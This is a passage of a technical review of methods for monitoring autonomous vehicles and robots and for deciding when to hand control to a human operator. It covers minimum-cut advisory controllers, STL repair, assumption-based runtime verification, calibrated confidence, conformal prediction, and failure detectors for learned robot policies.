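*Maximal Adaptation, Minimal Guidance* (Gitelson, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) instead bases some warnings on frequency. A robot and a person take turns in a shared workspace, and each has a task that the other doesn't know. The program computes which human behaviour would let the robot succeed. The robot always warns about human actions that are unsafe for its task. Other conditions must hold "infinitely often"; for instance, the person must keep choosing some helpful action. The robot counts how often the person passes up such an action and asks for cooperation when the frequency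 exceeds a threshold, α.

Gitelson and colleagues tested this in a cooking game with a simulated human. When both players had the same recipe, the robot never needed to ask for anything. When no soup could satisfy both recipes, a threshold of 0.07 let each player complete its own recipe about half the time. Higher thresholds favoured the human's recipe.

A frequency above the threshold doesn't prove that the liveness condition has failed. In the x and y example, alternating values would count as a violation half the time, which exceeds any threshold below 0.5, although nothing is wrong. The threshold therefore needs tuning for each task. A false alarm may be acceptable when a robot only displays a request to move a block, but a needless request to take over a car at speed is more serious.

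### Nothing left to cut

Step 4 doesn't work as printed. In the x and y example with T = 1, it removes D and with it all three edges in the graph, leaving only the artificial links to cut. This happens even though the example meets the condition that every start is at least T steps from failure. Li and colleagues nevertheless cut the three edges into D.

Step 4 is probably meant to merge the removed nodes into the sink instead of deleting them, so that the edges leading into them can still be cut. This would also explain why step 3 gives a cost to edges into failure-prone nodes, since that cost would never matter if step 4 always deleted those edges.

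Deleting the nodes can also make the result wrong in larger graphs. Suppose a node has one edge directly into the deleted region and another that leads there through an intermediate node. Deletion removes the direct edge, so the program might cut only the longer route and leave the environment a way to force a failure. Merging the nodes into the sink avoids this error.

A smaller problem is that Li and colleagues call a state of the automatic controller failure-prone if its values match those of any failure-prone node, whatever the environment's memory contains. Start 3 has the same values as D, so by this definition the controller can start in a failure-prone state with *auto* still true, which conditional correctness forbids. The proof uses distances between nodes of the graph and doesn't cover the case where two nodes have the same values.

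### The car-following result

For the car-following example, Li and colleagues set T = 1 and obtained three conditions. All of them apply when A is on square 4, B on square 6 and C on square 1. The advisory controller then requests a takeover if the next move is one of these:

| B moves to | C moves to | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 | B advances one square and C advances two |
| 6 | 3 | B stays and C advances one |
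| 6 | 5 | B stays and C advances two |

C can force A to lose B within one step in two situations. In both, C is on 5 and B is on 8, while A is on either 4 or 6. Only the first move in the table leads directly to one of these situations. After the other two moves, B still has to advance before one of them arises, so those alarms come earlier than T = 1 requires. The cost formula probably explains this, since an edge that doesn't end in a failure-prone node always has a lower cost than one that does.

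All three conditions concern the opening position. If B and C make a different move, the advisory controller has nothing more to monitor unless the cars are still on the same squares, and the automatic controller can keep following B under the original assumptions. The result is therefore easy to check, but this is a very small test.

The operator's role in this game is also unclear. From every node of the counterstrategy graph, the environment can force a failure against any controller that obeys A's rules, and the model gives the operator the same outputs as the automatic controller. A takeover can therefore help only if the other drivers depart from the counterstrategy, or if the operator can do something the model leaves out, such as sounding the horn.

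Hajnorouzi and colleagues do include the human driver in the game. Their program treats the driver's actions, like the environment's, as moves that the automation can't control, and a learned model limits which actions the driver can choose. This limit serves much the same purpose as the assumptions added in 2014, because it excludes moves that might otherwise leave the automation without a winning strategy.

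### How much warning T provides

The T steps in the proof start from the state before the violating move. The alarm can sound only when the environment makes that move, which uses up the first step and leaves T − 1 steps before the earliest failure-prone state. With T = 5 and steps of half a second, the driver would have 2 seconds instead of 2.5. A designer who wants T full steps after the alarm should run the procedure with T + 1.

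With T = 1, the move that triggers the alarm can also leave the controller unable to guarantee that it will avoid failure. In the car-following example, A still has B in view when the alarm sounds, but if C continues with its plan, no legal move by A can keep it from losing sight of B.

### What the minimum cut minimises

The procedure minimises the total weight of the cut edges, not the number of takeover requests. The formula accounts for how likely the environment is to make a move from a given state, but not for how likely the game is to reach that state.

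A small example with invented numbers shows the difference. A failure requires three moves in a row, from state a to b, from b to d, and from d to the failure. The environment has ten legal moves at a and four each at b and d. All moves are equally likely, and all except the dangerous one lead to safety. With a penalty of 1 everywhere, the costs are:

| Cut | Cost | Runs with an alarm | Alarms that a failure would follow |
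|---|---|---|---|
| a to b | 1 × 3/10 = 0.3 | 10% | 6.25% |
| b to d | 1 × 2/4 = 0.5 | 2.5% | 25% |
| d to failure | 1 | 0.625% | 100% |

The procedure chooses the first cut because it has the lowest penalty. The second cut would call the operator only a quarter as often and still warn of the same failures in time for T = 1. A designer could change the result by raising the penalty at a, but would need to know how often the system reaches each state, which the formula does not include.

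Li and colleagues assume for ease of presentation that moves are equally likely, and note that other probabilities would also work. The choice matters because the number of legal moves depends on how the designer draws the grid. If each square of road were split in two, car C would have more legal moves per step and some edges would have lower weights, although the traffic would be the same. Real drivers also don't choose at random among all legal moves.

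The procedure also counts edges in the cut, although the advisory controller monitors moves. If A has three legal replies to one move by C, the graph can contain three edges for that move, and the procedure may count all three even though a single alarm condition covers them. When several counterstrategies require several rounds, each round finds the minimum cut in its own graph, and the combined total need not be the minimum overall.

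### When a continuous plan has no solution

Squares and true-or-false variables describe a moving car only crudely, so Chapter 10 of Sadigh's thesis uses continuous positions and speeds. It covers the same research as *Diagnosis and Repair for Synthesis from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Ghosh, Sadigh and colleagues, 2016). Signal temporal logic (STL) adds numbers and time limits to LTL. For example, G[0,8](p ≥ 25) means that position p stays at least 25 for the next 8 seconds. In STL, a formula's robustness is the margin by which it holds or fails. If the lowest value of p in those 8 seconds is 27, the robustness is 2.

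The controller plans a fixed number of steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. Each plan solves an optimisation problem whose constraints express the STL formula and the car's physics. If the constraints conflict, the problem has no solution, which is the continuous counterpart of an unrealizable specification.

Ghosh and colleagues use the solver to find out why a problem has no solution. The solver returns a set of constraints that can't all hold together, though the rest could if any one were removed. The program traces these constraints back to the parts of the formula they came from. It then adds a "slack", an amount by which the constraint may be broken, to each of those parts and finds the smallest slacks that make the problem solvable. From these, it suggests a change to the numbers in the specification.

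In one of Sadigh's simulations, a car has to change lanes between other cars. After 1.2 seconds, planning fails because a collision is possible before the car can complete the manoeuvre. The program suggests raising the car's acceleration limit from 1 to 3.5 and its speed limit from 1 to 1.54. In another simulation, the car is waiting in the middle of an intersection to turn left when the traffic light turns red. The suggested acceleration limit is 11.9, nearly twelve times the original. Such a change makes sense if the old limit was there for comfort, but changing it in the formula would not help the car if it described what the engine and tyres can do.

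In a race scenario, the controlled car must reach a speed of 0.5 if the other car starts at 0.5 or more. The other car starts at 0.55, and the controlled car can't accelerate fast enough. If the designer penalizes changes to the assumption less than changes to the guarantee, the program raises the threshold in the assumption to 0.56. The other car no longer meets it, so the controlled car doesn't have to do anything, and the promise is empty, as in the x and y example. If the designer reverses the penalties, the program lowers the required speed to 0.2, which the controlled car must still reach.

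A second race scenario gives a more useful result. The other car may accelerate at any rate up to 2, and the controlled car must exceed a speed of 0.5 whenever the other car does. The program alternates between planning for the controlled car and searching for the other car's worst response, and finds that no plan works against every response. It then tightens the assumption until a plan exists, which limits the other car's acceleration to 1.24. A monitor could check this limit on the road, much as the 2014 design checks for excluded moves.

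Sadigh presents the diagnosis as a basis for transferring control to a person, but the chapter does not implement the transfer. It has no advisory controller and no counterpart to T, so the planning failure may appear too late for a driver to respond. The solver also needed 2 seconds in the lane-change case and 5 seconds in the left-turn case, so the system would have to request a takeover as soon as planning failed and explain later, if at all. The program could also change the specification without involving the driver, as in the automatic repair methods of Georgescu and colleagues and *INPROVF* (2025).

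Malik (2026) reimplemented the 2016 method in *A Geometric Decision Procedure for STL Feasibility and Repair* and found another weakness. The method checks the formula only at sampled times, such as every 0.2 seconds, so a plan can pass at every sample and violate the formula in between. In Malik's example, a robot has to reach a region within 2 seconds and stay there for 8. This is impossible because the robot needs at least 3.75 seconds to get there. The 2016 method suggested a later arrival and a stay of only 6.2 seconds, but the robot still left the region by 5 millimetres between two samples.

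Malik's alternative computes from the robot's current state whether the task is certain to be achievable, without stepping through time. In this example it took 0.23 milliseconds, fast enough to repeat at every control step, compared with about 1.07 seconds for the reimplemented method. However, the check is cautious. It kept the full 8-second stay but moved the deadline from 2 seconds to 16.6, although 3.75 would have been enough. A failed check means only that the method could not certify the task, so using it to trigger takeover requests would sometimes make the operator take over from a controller that could have finished the task.

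## Estimating whether assumptions hold when they cannot be observed directly

The advisory controller in the car-following example needs the exact squares that B and C occupy. A real car has only estimates of where other cars are, and other conditions behind the controller's guarantee are even harder to check. No sensor measures the other sensors' errors or how well the car's equations of motion fit a wet road. A monitor has to infer both from observations that have more than one possible explanation.

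In *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018) searched for regions of inputs in which a neural network reliably gives the right output. For a drone collision-avoidance system, they proved 177 regions safe, though 52 of the proofs ruled out only particular wrong outputs. They proposed run-time guards that trigger a fail-safe action when an input falls outside the proved regions. A guard can check whether the reported distance and angle to the other drone lie inside a region, but it cannot check whether those reported values are accurate.

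### Verdicts beyond true and false

Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta (2019), in *Assumption-Based Runtime Verification with Partial Observability and Resets*, give the monitor a model of the system as its assumption. Some of the model's variables may be unobservable. After each observation, the monitor updates two sets of states that the system could currently be in. Both sets come from runs of the model that fit the observations, one from runs that satisfy the monitored condition and the other from runs that violate it.

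| Runs that satisfy the condition | Runs that violate it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Some remain | None remain | Satisfied |
| None remain | Some remain | Violated |
| Some remain | Some remain | Unknown |
| None remain | None remain | Out of model |

The "out of model" verdict matters most for a takeover, because it means that nothing the model allows could have produced the observations. A designer who wants only this check can monitor a condition that is always true, so that the monitor reports "satisfied" until the observations contradict the model. The monitor can't detect a violation if the observations still fit the model, so a vague model or poor sensors will make the verdict rare.

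The model can also help the monitor warn earlier. In one example, bottles on a factory line receive a red ingredient at the first position and a green one at the second, and must contain both at the third. The monitor can't observe the fault that makes a filling fail. In a run with a fault at step 4, the monitor with the factory model reported a violation at step 6, because a bottle that misses an ingredient doesn't receive it later. Without the model, it reported the violation at step 10, when the bottle had reached the third position.

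Assumptions can make some liveness properties monitorable. One such property requires that every request eventually be answered. If the system can enter the answering state at most twice and has already entered it twice, any further request will go unanswered, so the monitor can report a violation. Under this artificial assumption, 8 of 55 standard specification patterns became monitorable.

A monitor for takeovers also has to remain useful after the first alarm. Suppose the monitored condition is "p never happens" and the assumption is "p happens at most once". When p happens, the monitor reports a violation. If someone deals with the problem and resets the monitor, it reports "satisfied", because under the assumption p will not happen again. If p does happen again, the monitor reports "out of model". It can do this because the reset, unlike a plain restart, keeps the record of the first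 p.

*Assumption-Based Runtime Verification of Infinite-State Systems* (Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta, 2021) extends the method to systems with infinitely many states. *Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability* (2024) adds real-time deadlines and inexact observations, and still gives a separate verdict when observations contradict the assumption.

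Observations can also fail to arrive. *Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence* (2026) marks each verdict to show whether the evidence is complete. The monitor must avoid a "silent false all-clear", in which it reports no violation and complete evidence although the full record contains a violation. A monitor that always returns "unknown" would avoid this error but be useless, so the paper also requires the correct verdict within a bounded delay whenever no evidence is missing. In a takeover design, "no violation, evidence incomplete" may be reason enough to alert the operator.

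### Monitors learned from simulation

All of these monitors require someone to write down the assumption first. For a neural network that processes camera images, designers often know what the machine should achieve but not the conditions under which it will succeed. Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021), in *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, learn these conditions from simulations. Seshia, a co-author, also worked on the 2014 takeover design.

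Torfah and colleagues use the example of TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a runway. A neural network estimates the distance from the centreline using images from a camera on the wing. The aircraft has to get within 2.5 metres of the centreline within 10 seconds and stay there. The team ran 500 simulations with varying times of day, weather and starting positions. They labelled each moment by whether the aircraft would meet the requirement in at least 8 of 10 time steps, starting 5 steps later. A learning program then built a decision tree that predicts the label.

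The tree uses only information that the aircraft could observe reliably during operation, such as the time of day and the weather. It excludes the camera images and the network's output because the monitor is meant to catch errors in them.

The first monitor mostly raised alarms between noon and 6 pm in clear weather. The aircraft's own shadow was interfering with the network's predictions, probably because the network had too few training images from those conditions. The aircraft still left the centreline in many simulations, near the markers 1,000 feet down the runway. Long black skid marks covered the line there, and the first monitor had no information about them. A second monitor that had this information raised an alarm after 10 time steps on a marked stretch, switched to manual control and returned control to TaxiNet afterwards.

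The learned conditions can therefore cover only the features that the designer lists, and nothing in the first monitor's output showed that a feature was missing. A real aircraft would also need a source of information about skid marks other than the camera, such as a map of the runway. The "manual control" was a simple program imitating a person, so the tests did not measure how a pilot would respond.

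Torfah and colleagues tuned the learning to accept more false alarms in exchange for fewer missed departures from the runway, but reported no rates for either. They also suggested searching the simulator for cases that a candidate monitor gets wrong, then using those cases to improve it.

### Calibrated confidence

A decision tree that outputs only "alarm" or "no alarm" doesn't show how close the decision was. *CUBICS* (2026) finds that run-time monitoring still typically produces such signals instead of a quantified confidence, although even a simple context such as rain or night may be uncertain. *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (2025) shows that if the system is a finite Markov chain (its next state depends only on its current one), a monitor can always give a true-or-false verdict with a confidence level, even without knowing the system's probabilities.

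Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, connect confidence to a proof. Their method has three steps:

1. Verify the controller under explicit assumptions, and write down a logical formula over those assumptions that is sufficient for safety.
2. Build a monitor for each assumption that estimates the probability that it holds, given the observations so far.
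3. Combine the estimates into one confidence that the proof applies at this moment.

A low combined confidence can prompt a switch to a backup controller, a recovery manoeuvre or a request for human help.

The numbers are useful only if they match reality. A monitor is calibrated if, among all the moments when it outputs 0.8, the assumption holds about 80% of the time. Let M be the monitor's output and A the event that the assumption holds. The expected calibration error is the average gap between the two:

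ECE = E[ |P(A | M) − M| ]

This treats too much confidence and too little confidence alike. For safety, too much is worse, because it can suppress an alarm. Ruchkin and colleagues therefore introduced the conservative calibration error, the largest amount by which the monitor is overconfident at any output p:

CCE = max over p of [ p − P(A | M = p) ]

If the CCE is zero or negative, the monitor is never overconfident. Suppose a monitor outputs 0.9 half the time and 0.5 the other half. If the assumption holds in 80% of the first group and 60% of the second, the ECE and CCE are both 0.1. If the first figure is 95% instead, the ECE is 0.075 and the CCE is −0.05. The monitor is still inaccurate, but it underestimates how often the assumption holds, which is the safer error.

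Raw monitors are often badly calibrated. Ruchkin and colleagues correct each one with Platt scaling, which passes its output through an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers. They fit these numbers to past cases in which they know whether the assumption held. A weight, λ, controls how heavily the fit penalises overconfidence. But calibration alone isn't enough, because a monitor that always outputs the long-run frequency with which the assumption holds is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish a dangerous moment from a safe one.

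### Combining two confidences

Suppose one calibrated monitor gives a confidence of 0.9 that the car started in a state covered by the proof, and another gives a confidence of 0.7 that the car is moving as the model predicts. The proof needs both assumptions. If they are independent, the probability that both hold is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63.

If two assumptions fail independently, multiplying their separate probabilities of holding gives the probability that both hold, so different teams can build and calibrate the monitors without collecting joint data. Without independence, if the first assumption holds with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.7, the probability that both hold could be anywhere from 0.6, if they never fail together, to 0.7, if the first never fails without the second.

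When two assumptions must both hold, a shared cause of violations makes it more likely that they do, so treating them as independent is too cautious. With confidences of 0.9 and 0.7, independence gives a probability of 0.63, while a shared cause pushes the true probability towards 0.7. Ruchkin and colleagues write that treating assumptions as independent is conservative unless their violations share a cause, but this warning fits redundant sensors, where one working sensor is enough. With the same confidences, independence gives a probability of 1 − 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.97 that at least one sensor works, but if the same fog blinds both, the true probability can be as low as 0.9.

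The main alternative to multiplying the monitors' probabilities is to take a weighted average, with more weight on the monitor whose output varies less. If two monitors give 0.9 and 0.7, their equally weighted average is 0.8, but the probability that both assumptions hold can be at most 0.7. An average is never lower than its smallest input, so it is a poor fit for assumptions that must all hold. Its advantage is that one bad monitor affects it less than it would affect a product.

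The theory reflects this difference. Let ε₁ and ε₂ be the largest calibration gaps of the two monitors at any output. Under the conditions below, the ECE of the product is at most the larger of 4ε₁ε₂ and

√(Var M₁ × Var M₂) + ε₁ + ε₂ + ε₁ε₂

If both gaps are 0.05 and both variances are 0.04, the bound is about 0.14. The corresponding bound for the weighted average includes the larger of the two weights, so it is always at least 0.5, which makes it nearly useless.

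These results require the assumptions to be independent once the combined confidence is known. The combined confidence must also add no information about an assumption beyond what that assumption's monitor already provides. For the product, knowing the combined confidence must not make either monitor's output more variable. Ruchkin and colleagues proved the bounds only for two assumptions. The product shrinks as assumptions are added. Ten independent assumptions at 0.95 each give a combined confidence of only 0.60.

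### From confidence in the assumptions to confidence in safety

An operator cares about whether the machine is safe, and a machine can stay safe after its assumptions fail. The central theorem of Ruchkin and colleagues bounds the error that this adds:

ECE for safety ≤ e₁ + e₂ + e₃

- e₁ limits the probability that the real system stays safe when it behaves in a way the model doesn't include.
- e₂ limits the probability that the modelled system stays safe when the assumptions fail.
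- e₃ limits the combined monitor's ECE for the assumptions themselves.

When the assumptions fail, the monitor reports low confidence, which is misleading if the system stays safe, so that outcome counts as an error. The method therefore works best with assumptions whose failure nearly always leads to an accident. The proof supports a tighter bound than the theorem states, because e₁ + e₂ only matters when the assumptions fail. If they fail 10% of the time, e₁ + e₂ adds only a tenth as much to the bound.

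Overconfidence is easier to bound. If the assumptions guarantee safety, the CCE for safety is no larger than the CCE for the assumptions, because cases where the system stays safe even though the assumptions fail can only make the monitor's confidence in safety too low.

### The mountain car and the underwater vehicle

Ruchkin and colleagues tested the method on two simulated systems with neural network controllers. One, the mountain car, is a standard learning problem in which a weak car has to back up one slope to gain enough speed to climb the other. A run is safe if the car reaches the top within 110 steps. The first assumption covers the starting position and the sensor noise. The second is that the car moves as the model predicts for the gentler of two possible hills. Some of the 2,002 runs used the steeper hill.

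The underwater vehicle inspects a pipeline and must stay between 10 and 50 metres from it for the next 30 seconds. It starts out heading towards the pipeline and needs to turn sharply. The first assumption covers its position and heading, and the second covers its motion. In 194 runs, a fin had a 33% chance of getting stuck and limiting the turn.

In both systems, the first monitor simulates many possible states, weights them by how well they fit the observations, and outputs the share of the weight inside the verified set. The second monitor tests whether the last few observations could have come from the model.

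The table shows how well each monitor predicted safety. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen safe case gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen unsafe one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Monitor | Car: AUC | Car: ECE | Vehicle: AUC | Vehicle: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First alone | 0.699 | 0.285 | 0.796 | 0.111 |
| Second alone | 0.674 | 0.241 | 0.659 | 0.239 |
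| Product | 0.784 | 0.129 | 0.821 | 0.107 |
| Weighted average | 0.742 | 0.223 | 0.807 | 0.188 |
| Logistic regression | 0.764 | 0.129 | 0.829 | 0.079 |
| Sequential Bayes | 0.760 | 0.328 | 0.917 | 0.140 |

The product predicted safety better than either monitor alone, clearly for the car but only slightly for the vehicle. The last two methods learn from joint data how to combine the monitors. This helped a great deal for the vehicle, where sequential Bayes reached an AUC of 0.917, but neither method beat the product's AUC for the car.

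When the assumptions failed, the car still succeeded in 18% of cases and the vehicle stayed safe in 6%. These low figures help explain why confidence in the assumptions was a good guide to safety. They also fit the theorem, since for the car the product's ECE for the assumptions (0.087) plus 0.18 is 0.267, well above the measured 0.129. In traffic, where other drivers often yield and many violations are harmless, the share of safe outcomes would probably be much higher and the same kind of monitor would be too pessimistic.

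The most worrying result came from an attempt to make the monitors more cautious. Raising λ from 0.5 to 0.8 made the vehicle's product monitor conservative, lowering its CCE for safety from 0.184 to −0.08, but nearly tripled its ECE to 0.31. For the car, the CCE barely changed, from 0.18 to 0.176. The car's second monitor became more cautious on average but less cautious when its output was 0.9 or higher, which is when a takeover design would not call the operator. Ruchkin and colleagues suggest using confidence as an early warning rather than as the final decision about safety.

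### Checking the model itself

The 2021 experiments were small and entirely simulated. Later work has gone in several directions. *Alignment Monitoring* (Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues, 2025) tests a single broad assumption, that the verified model still predicts the system. At each step, the model gives probabilities for the next state, and the monitor scores them against what happens. One possible score is the Brier score, which runs from 0 to 2 and is lower for better predictions. The monitor then outputs an interval for the average expected score so far.

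The designer chooses the minimum probability, such as 95%, that the interval is correct at every step of the run. This guarantee requires almost no assumptions about the environment. The monitor takes about 260 microseconds per step, even with a million possible next states. But it has to observe the system's full state, so it can't handle the hidden positions and noise levels that the 2021 method was built for.

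The method also accumulates evidence slowly. If the score's squared deviations average 0.1 per step, the published formula gives a 95% interval of about ±0.35 around the estimate after 100 steps and ±0.06 after 1,000. Because the score is an average over the whole run, a sudden change late in a long drive would hardly affect it. The method seems better suited to detecting a model that has been wrong for some time than to giving a driver a few seconds' notice. A weighted version can give more importance to selected events, such as leaving a state that the model treats as permanently safe.

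*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) also uses confidence on a slower timescale. It keeps assumption monitors for problems such as noisy or missing sensor data, and adds a confidence score for each goal in the system's safety argument. If a score falls below its threshold, the goal is reopened for review, a job more for engineers than for a driver.

Other researchers predict safety without monitoring named assumptions. Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025), in *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, use recent camera images to estimate the probability that a car will stay on the track for a given number of future frames. They need no equations of motion or camera model. Over long horizons, predicting future images, or a compressed form of them, and then judging whether they look safe worked better than predicting safety in a single step. The tests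 included small physical racing cars and two simulated systems. Henzinger, Kresse and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Monitoring of Black-Box Dynamical Systems*, also predict a system's future states without a known model to warn of safety violations.

These methods measure what the operator cares about without requiring a list of every assumption. But a low probability of staying on the track does not identify what has gone wrong, so it doesn't meet Seshia and colleagues' requirement that an alarm should translate into an explanation. Failure detectors for learned robot policies have the same problem.

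### Conformal prediction and its own assumption

Mao and colleagues calibrate their probabilities with conformal prediction, now a common way to give a monitor a statistical guarantee. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025), for example, combines it with a prediction model and a comparison with similar past cases.

*Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (2026) describes the standard procedure. The developer sets aside *n* calibration examples and gives each a score for how far the prediction was from the outcome. For an error rate α, the threshold is the k-th smallest score, where

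k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 examples and an error rate of 10%, k is 90. Suppose that the scores are errors in predicting the gap to the car ahead in two seconds, and the 90th smallest is 1.8 metres. The next error will be at most 1.8 metres with a probability of at least 90%. A monitor can then raise an alarm whenever the predicted gap minus 1.8 metres is below the safe minimum. At most 10% of predictions can end with too small a gap and no alarm.

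The method works with any prediction program and any distribution of errors, but it requires the calibration examples and the new case to be exchangeable. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines examples as exchangeable if their joint distribution stays the same when they are reordered. In practice, the new drive has to resemble the drives used for calibration.

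The guarantee is also an average over all cases. If 10% of driving is in rain, a monitor could be right 95% of the time in dry weather and 45% of the time in rain, and still meet its 90% target. A separate threshold for rain would help, but the car would first have to detect rain reliably.

Li and colleagues note in their 2025 survey that conformal monitoring loses its statistical validity when conditions drift away from the calibration data. Rahaman (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, warns that safety guarantees from conformal planning fail when the environment changes. This is a problem for a takeover design, because an unfamiliar environment is a main reason to call the operator. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* points out that changing the controller can cause the same problem, since a controller with new safety margins creates situations that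 differ from those in the calibration data.

Weighted conformal prediction adjusts for changed conditions by giving more influence to calibration examples that resemble them, but the developer has to estimate how the conditions have changed. Robust conformal prediction widens the margin to allow for a shift of limited size. Rahaman combines it with a program that generates data for new environments, and uses the wider margin to cover differences between generated and real data. The resulting planner stayed safe under various shifts in a simulator, but its guarantee holds only if the shift is no larger than the margin allows.

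Adaptive conformal prediction adjusts the threshold during operation according to recent errors. *Green SARC* (2026), which concerns the cost of running AI agents, compares this method with a fixed threshold. After calibration on short conversations and a switch to long ones, the fixed threshold covered 98.8% of cases instead of the intended 90%, while the adaptive one covered 90.0%. The fixed threshold was too cautious and needlessly rejected work. In a vehicle, the same error would cause repeated needless takeover requests, and a shift in the opposite direction would cause missed alarms.

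Updating an adaptive threshold requires knowing the outcome of each prediction. If the prediction is another car's position, the sensors can measure the outcome two seconds later. It is much harder to check a prediction that the automatic controller will fail. When an alarm leads the operator to take over, nobody finds out whether the controller would have failed, so the outcomes are missing for those cases.

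## Detecting when a learned robot policy is likely to fail

Most of the monitors described so far start from a written condition or a model of the machine. Many robots now run on a learned policy, which comes with neither. The policy is a neural network that turns camera images and joint positions into movements, usually trained by imitation on recordings of people doing the task. Its only assumption, which is implicit, is that new situations will resemble those in the recordings, and nobody can say exactly what counts as resembling them. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, give the example of a robot that recognises a new cup but may not have learned how to grip it.

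The policy can also break this assumption by itself. A small error puts the robot in a position that no recording contains, where a larger error becomes more likely. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, Agia (2026) names these compounding errors among the main threats to learned policies in use.

Even a test that perfectly detected unfamiliar conditions would be a poor failure alarm. In *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024) trained a policy for two simulated robots that close a box together. It succeeded in 91% of runs under familiar conditions and in 41% of runs when the box had an unfamiliar size. An alarm that sounded for every unfamiliar box would be false in 41% of those runs, and it would miss the 9% of familiar runs that failed. Researchers therefore look for other signals that tend to accompany failure.

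### Unfamiliar observations

Novelty is still the most common signal. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) measures it with two neural networks. The first has fixed random weights, and the second learns to reproduce the first one's outputs on observations from successful runs. Their outputs differ more on unfamiliar observations, so the distance between them serves as a novelty score. Both networks receive images already processed by the policy's own image encoder, so the score depends on the features the policy uses, which are a better guide to failure than the raw images.

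A policy can succeed in unfamiliar conditions, so detectors that look for novelty can raise false alarms. In a box-closing task, Agia and colleagues tested three detectors that compare each observation with those from successful runs. When the box had an unfamiliar size, all three raised an alarm in every run, including the successful ones.

### Disagreement among possible actions

Many recent policies are generative, which means they can produce different actions for the same observation. A monitor can sample several actions and check whether they agree. Variance is a misleading measure of agreement when a task has more than one good solution. If half the samples go left around an obstacle and half go right, the variance is high even though the policy has two clear options.

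Römer and colleagues instead use entropy, which measures how widely the samples spread across bins. Suppose a monitor sorts eight sampled steering values into eight equal bins between −1 and 1. Four samples at −1 and four at 1 have a variance of 1 and an entropy of 1 bit. One sample in the middle of each bin, the case in which the policy has no clear plan, gives a variance of only 0.33 but an entropy of 3 bits.

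Their method, FIPER, adds up the novelty and entropy scores over a short window and raises an alarm only when both sums exceed their thresholds. The team tested it on five tasks: sorting blocks, stacking blocks, pushing a T-shaped object, folding a rope into a pretzel and pushing a chair. The last two used real robots. The team set the thresholds using 50 successful runs for each simulated task and 10 for each real one. FIPER's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on failed runs and its accuracy on successful runs, was 78%, compared with 69% for the best of four earlier methods. FIPER's score ranged from 66% for sorting to 96% for the chair.

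The choice of rule and threshold matters a great deal:

| Alarm when | Type of threshold | Failed runs with an alarm | Successful runs without an alarm | Average time of alarm (share of maximum run length) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores are high | Separate quantile for each time step | 91% | 65% | 30% |
| Both scores are high | Conformal band | 72% | 84% | 47% |
| Either score is high | Conformal constant | 93% | 43% | 20% |
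| Either score is high | Separate quantile for each time step | 100% | 5% | 2% |

The 78% comes from the first row, where more than a third of successful runs still caused an alarm. Römer and colleagues prove a limit on false alarms that applies to the conformal band in the second row, but not to the type of threshold in the first. Averaged over the settings they tried, the limit would be 5.5%, yet 16% of successful runs caused an alarm, probably because the proof covers only conditions like those in the calibration runs and the tests deliberately included others.

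### Changing plans and lack of progress

Some learned robot policies plan several movements ahead, carry out the first few and then plan again. If a policy plans 16 steps and executes 8, the last 8 steps of the old plan cover the same period as the first 8 of the new one. STAC, a measure developed by Agia and colleagues, samples many plans each time the policy plans and computes a statistical distance between the old and new distributions over the shared period. A robot may pass an obstacle on either side, but it should not keep switching between them. STAC adds up the distances during the run and raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold that 95% of successful calibration runs stay below.

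STAC classified 96% of the box-closing runs correctly. But a robot can also carry out a bad plan steadily, for example by putting an object in the wrong place or standing still. In tests where most failures were of this kind, STAC caught only 44%.

The full system, Sentinel, therefore adds a vision-language model, a general-purpose AI model that can answer questions about images. It receives a video of the run so far, a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit, and judges whether the robot is failing. It needs the video because, when given only a single image, it reported failure in every box-closing run. GPT-4o, one such model, took 14 seconds on average to answer. Agia and colleagues accept this delay because a robot that is only failing to make progress seldom needs urgent help. Together, STAC and the vision-language model caught 93% of the steady failures, with a 7%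 increase in false alarms. In 20 runs with a real robot pushing a chair, 10 of which failed, STAC caught 8 failures, the vision-language model caught 9, and the combination caught all 10, with one false alarm.

Römer and colleagues found that failed runs usually last longer, so adding up a score over the whole run gives them higher totals even if nothing else is unusual. In their comparison, running totals sometimes improved accuracy but delayed the alarm considerably. The results also depend on the settings. Agia and colleagues reported a balanced accuracy above 90% for STAC on the T-pushing task. Römer and colleagues got 71% with data from the same study, using a single window length for all five tasks and averaging over ten threshold levels.

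### Signals inside the policy

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a policy that turns images and written instructions into robot movements. One VLA can attempt many tasks, including some it was never trained on, so novelty alone is an even weaker sign that it will fail. According to *SAFE* (2025), VLAs at the time succeeded in 80–90% of attempts at familiar tasks and 30–60% of attempts at new ones.

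*SAFE* uses the numbers that the VLA computes in its last layer before it produces a movement. In a plot of these features for one VLA, failing runs from different tasks fell in the same region. A small network, trained on both successful and failed runs, turns the features into a failure score. Each training run needs only one label, so nobody has to mark when things went wrong.

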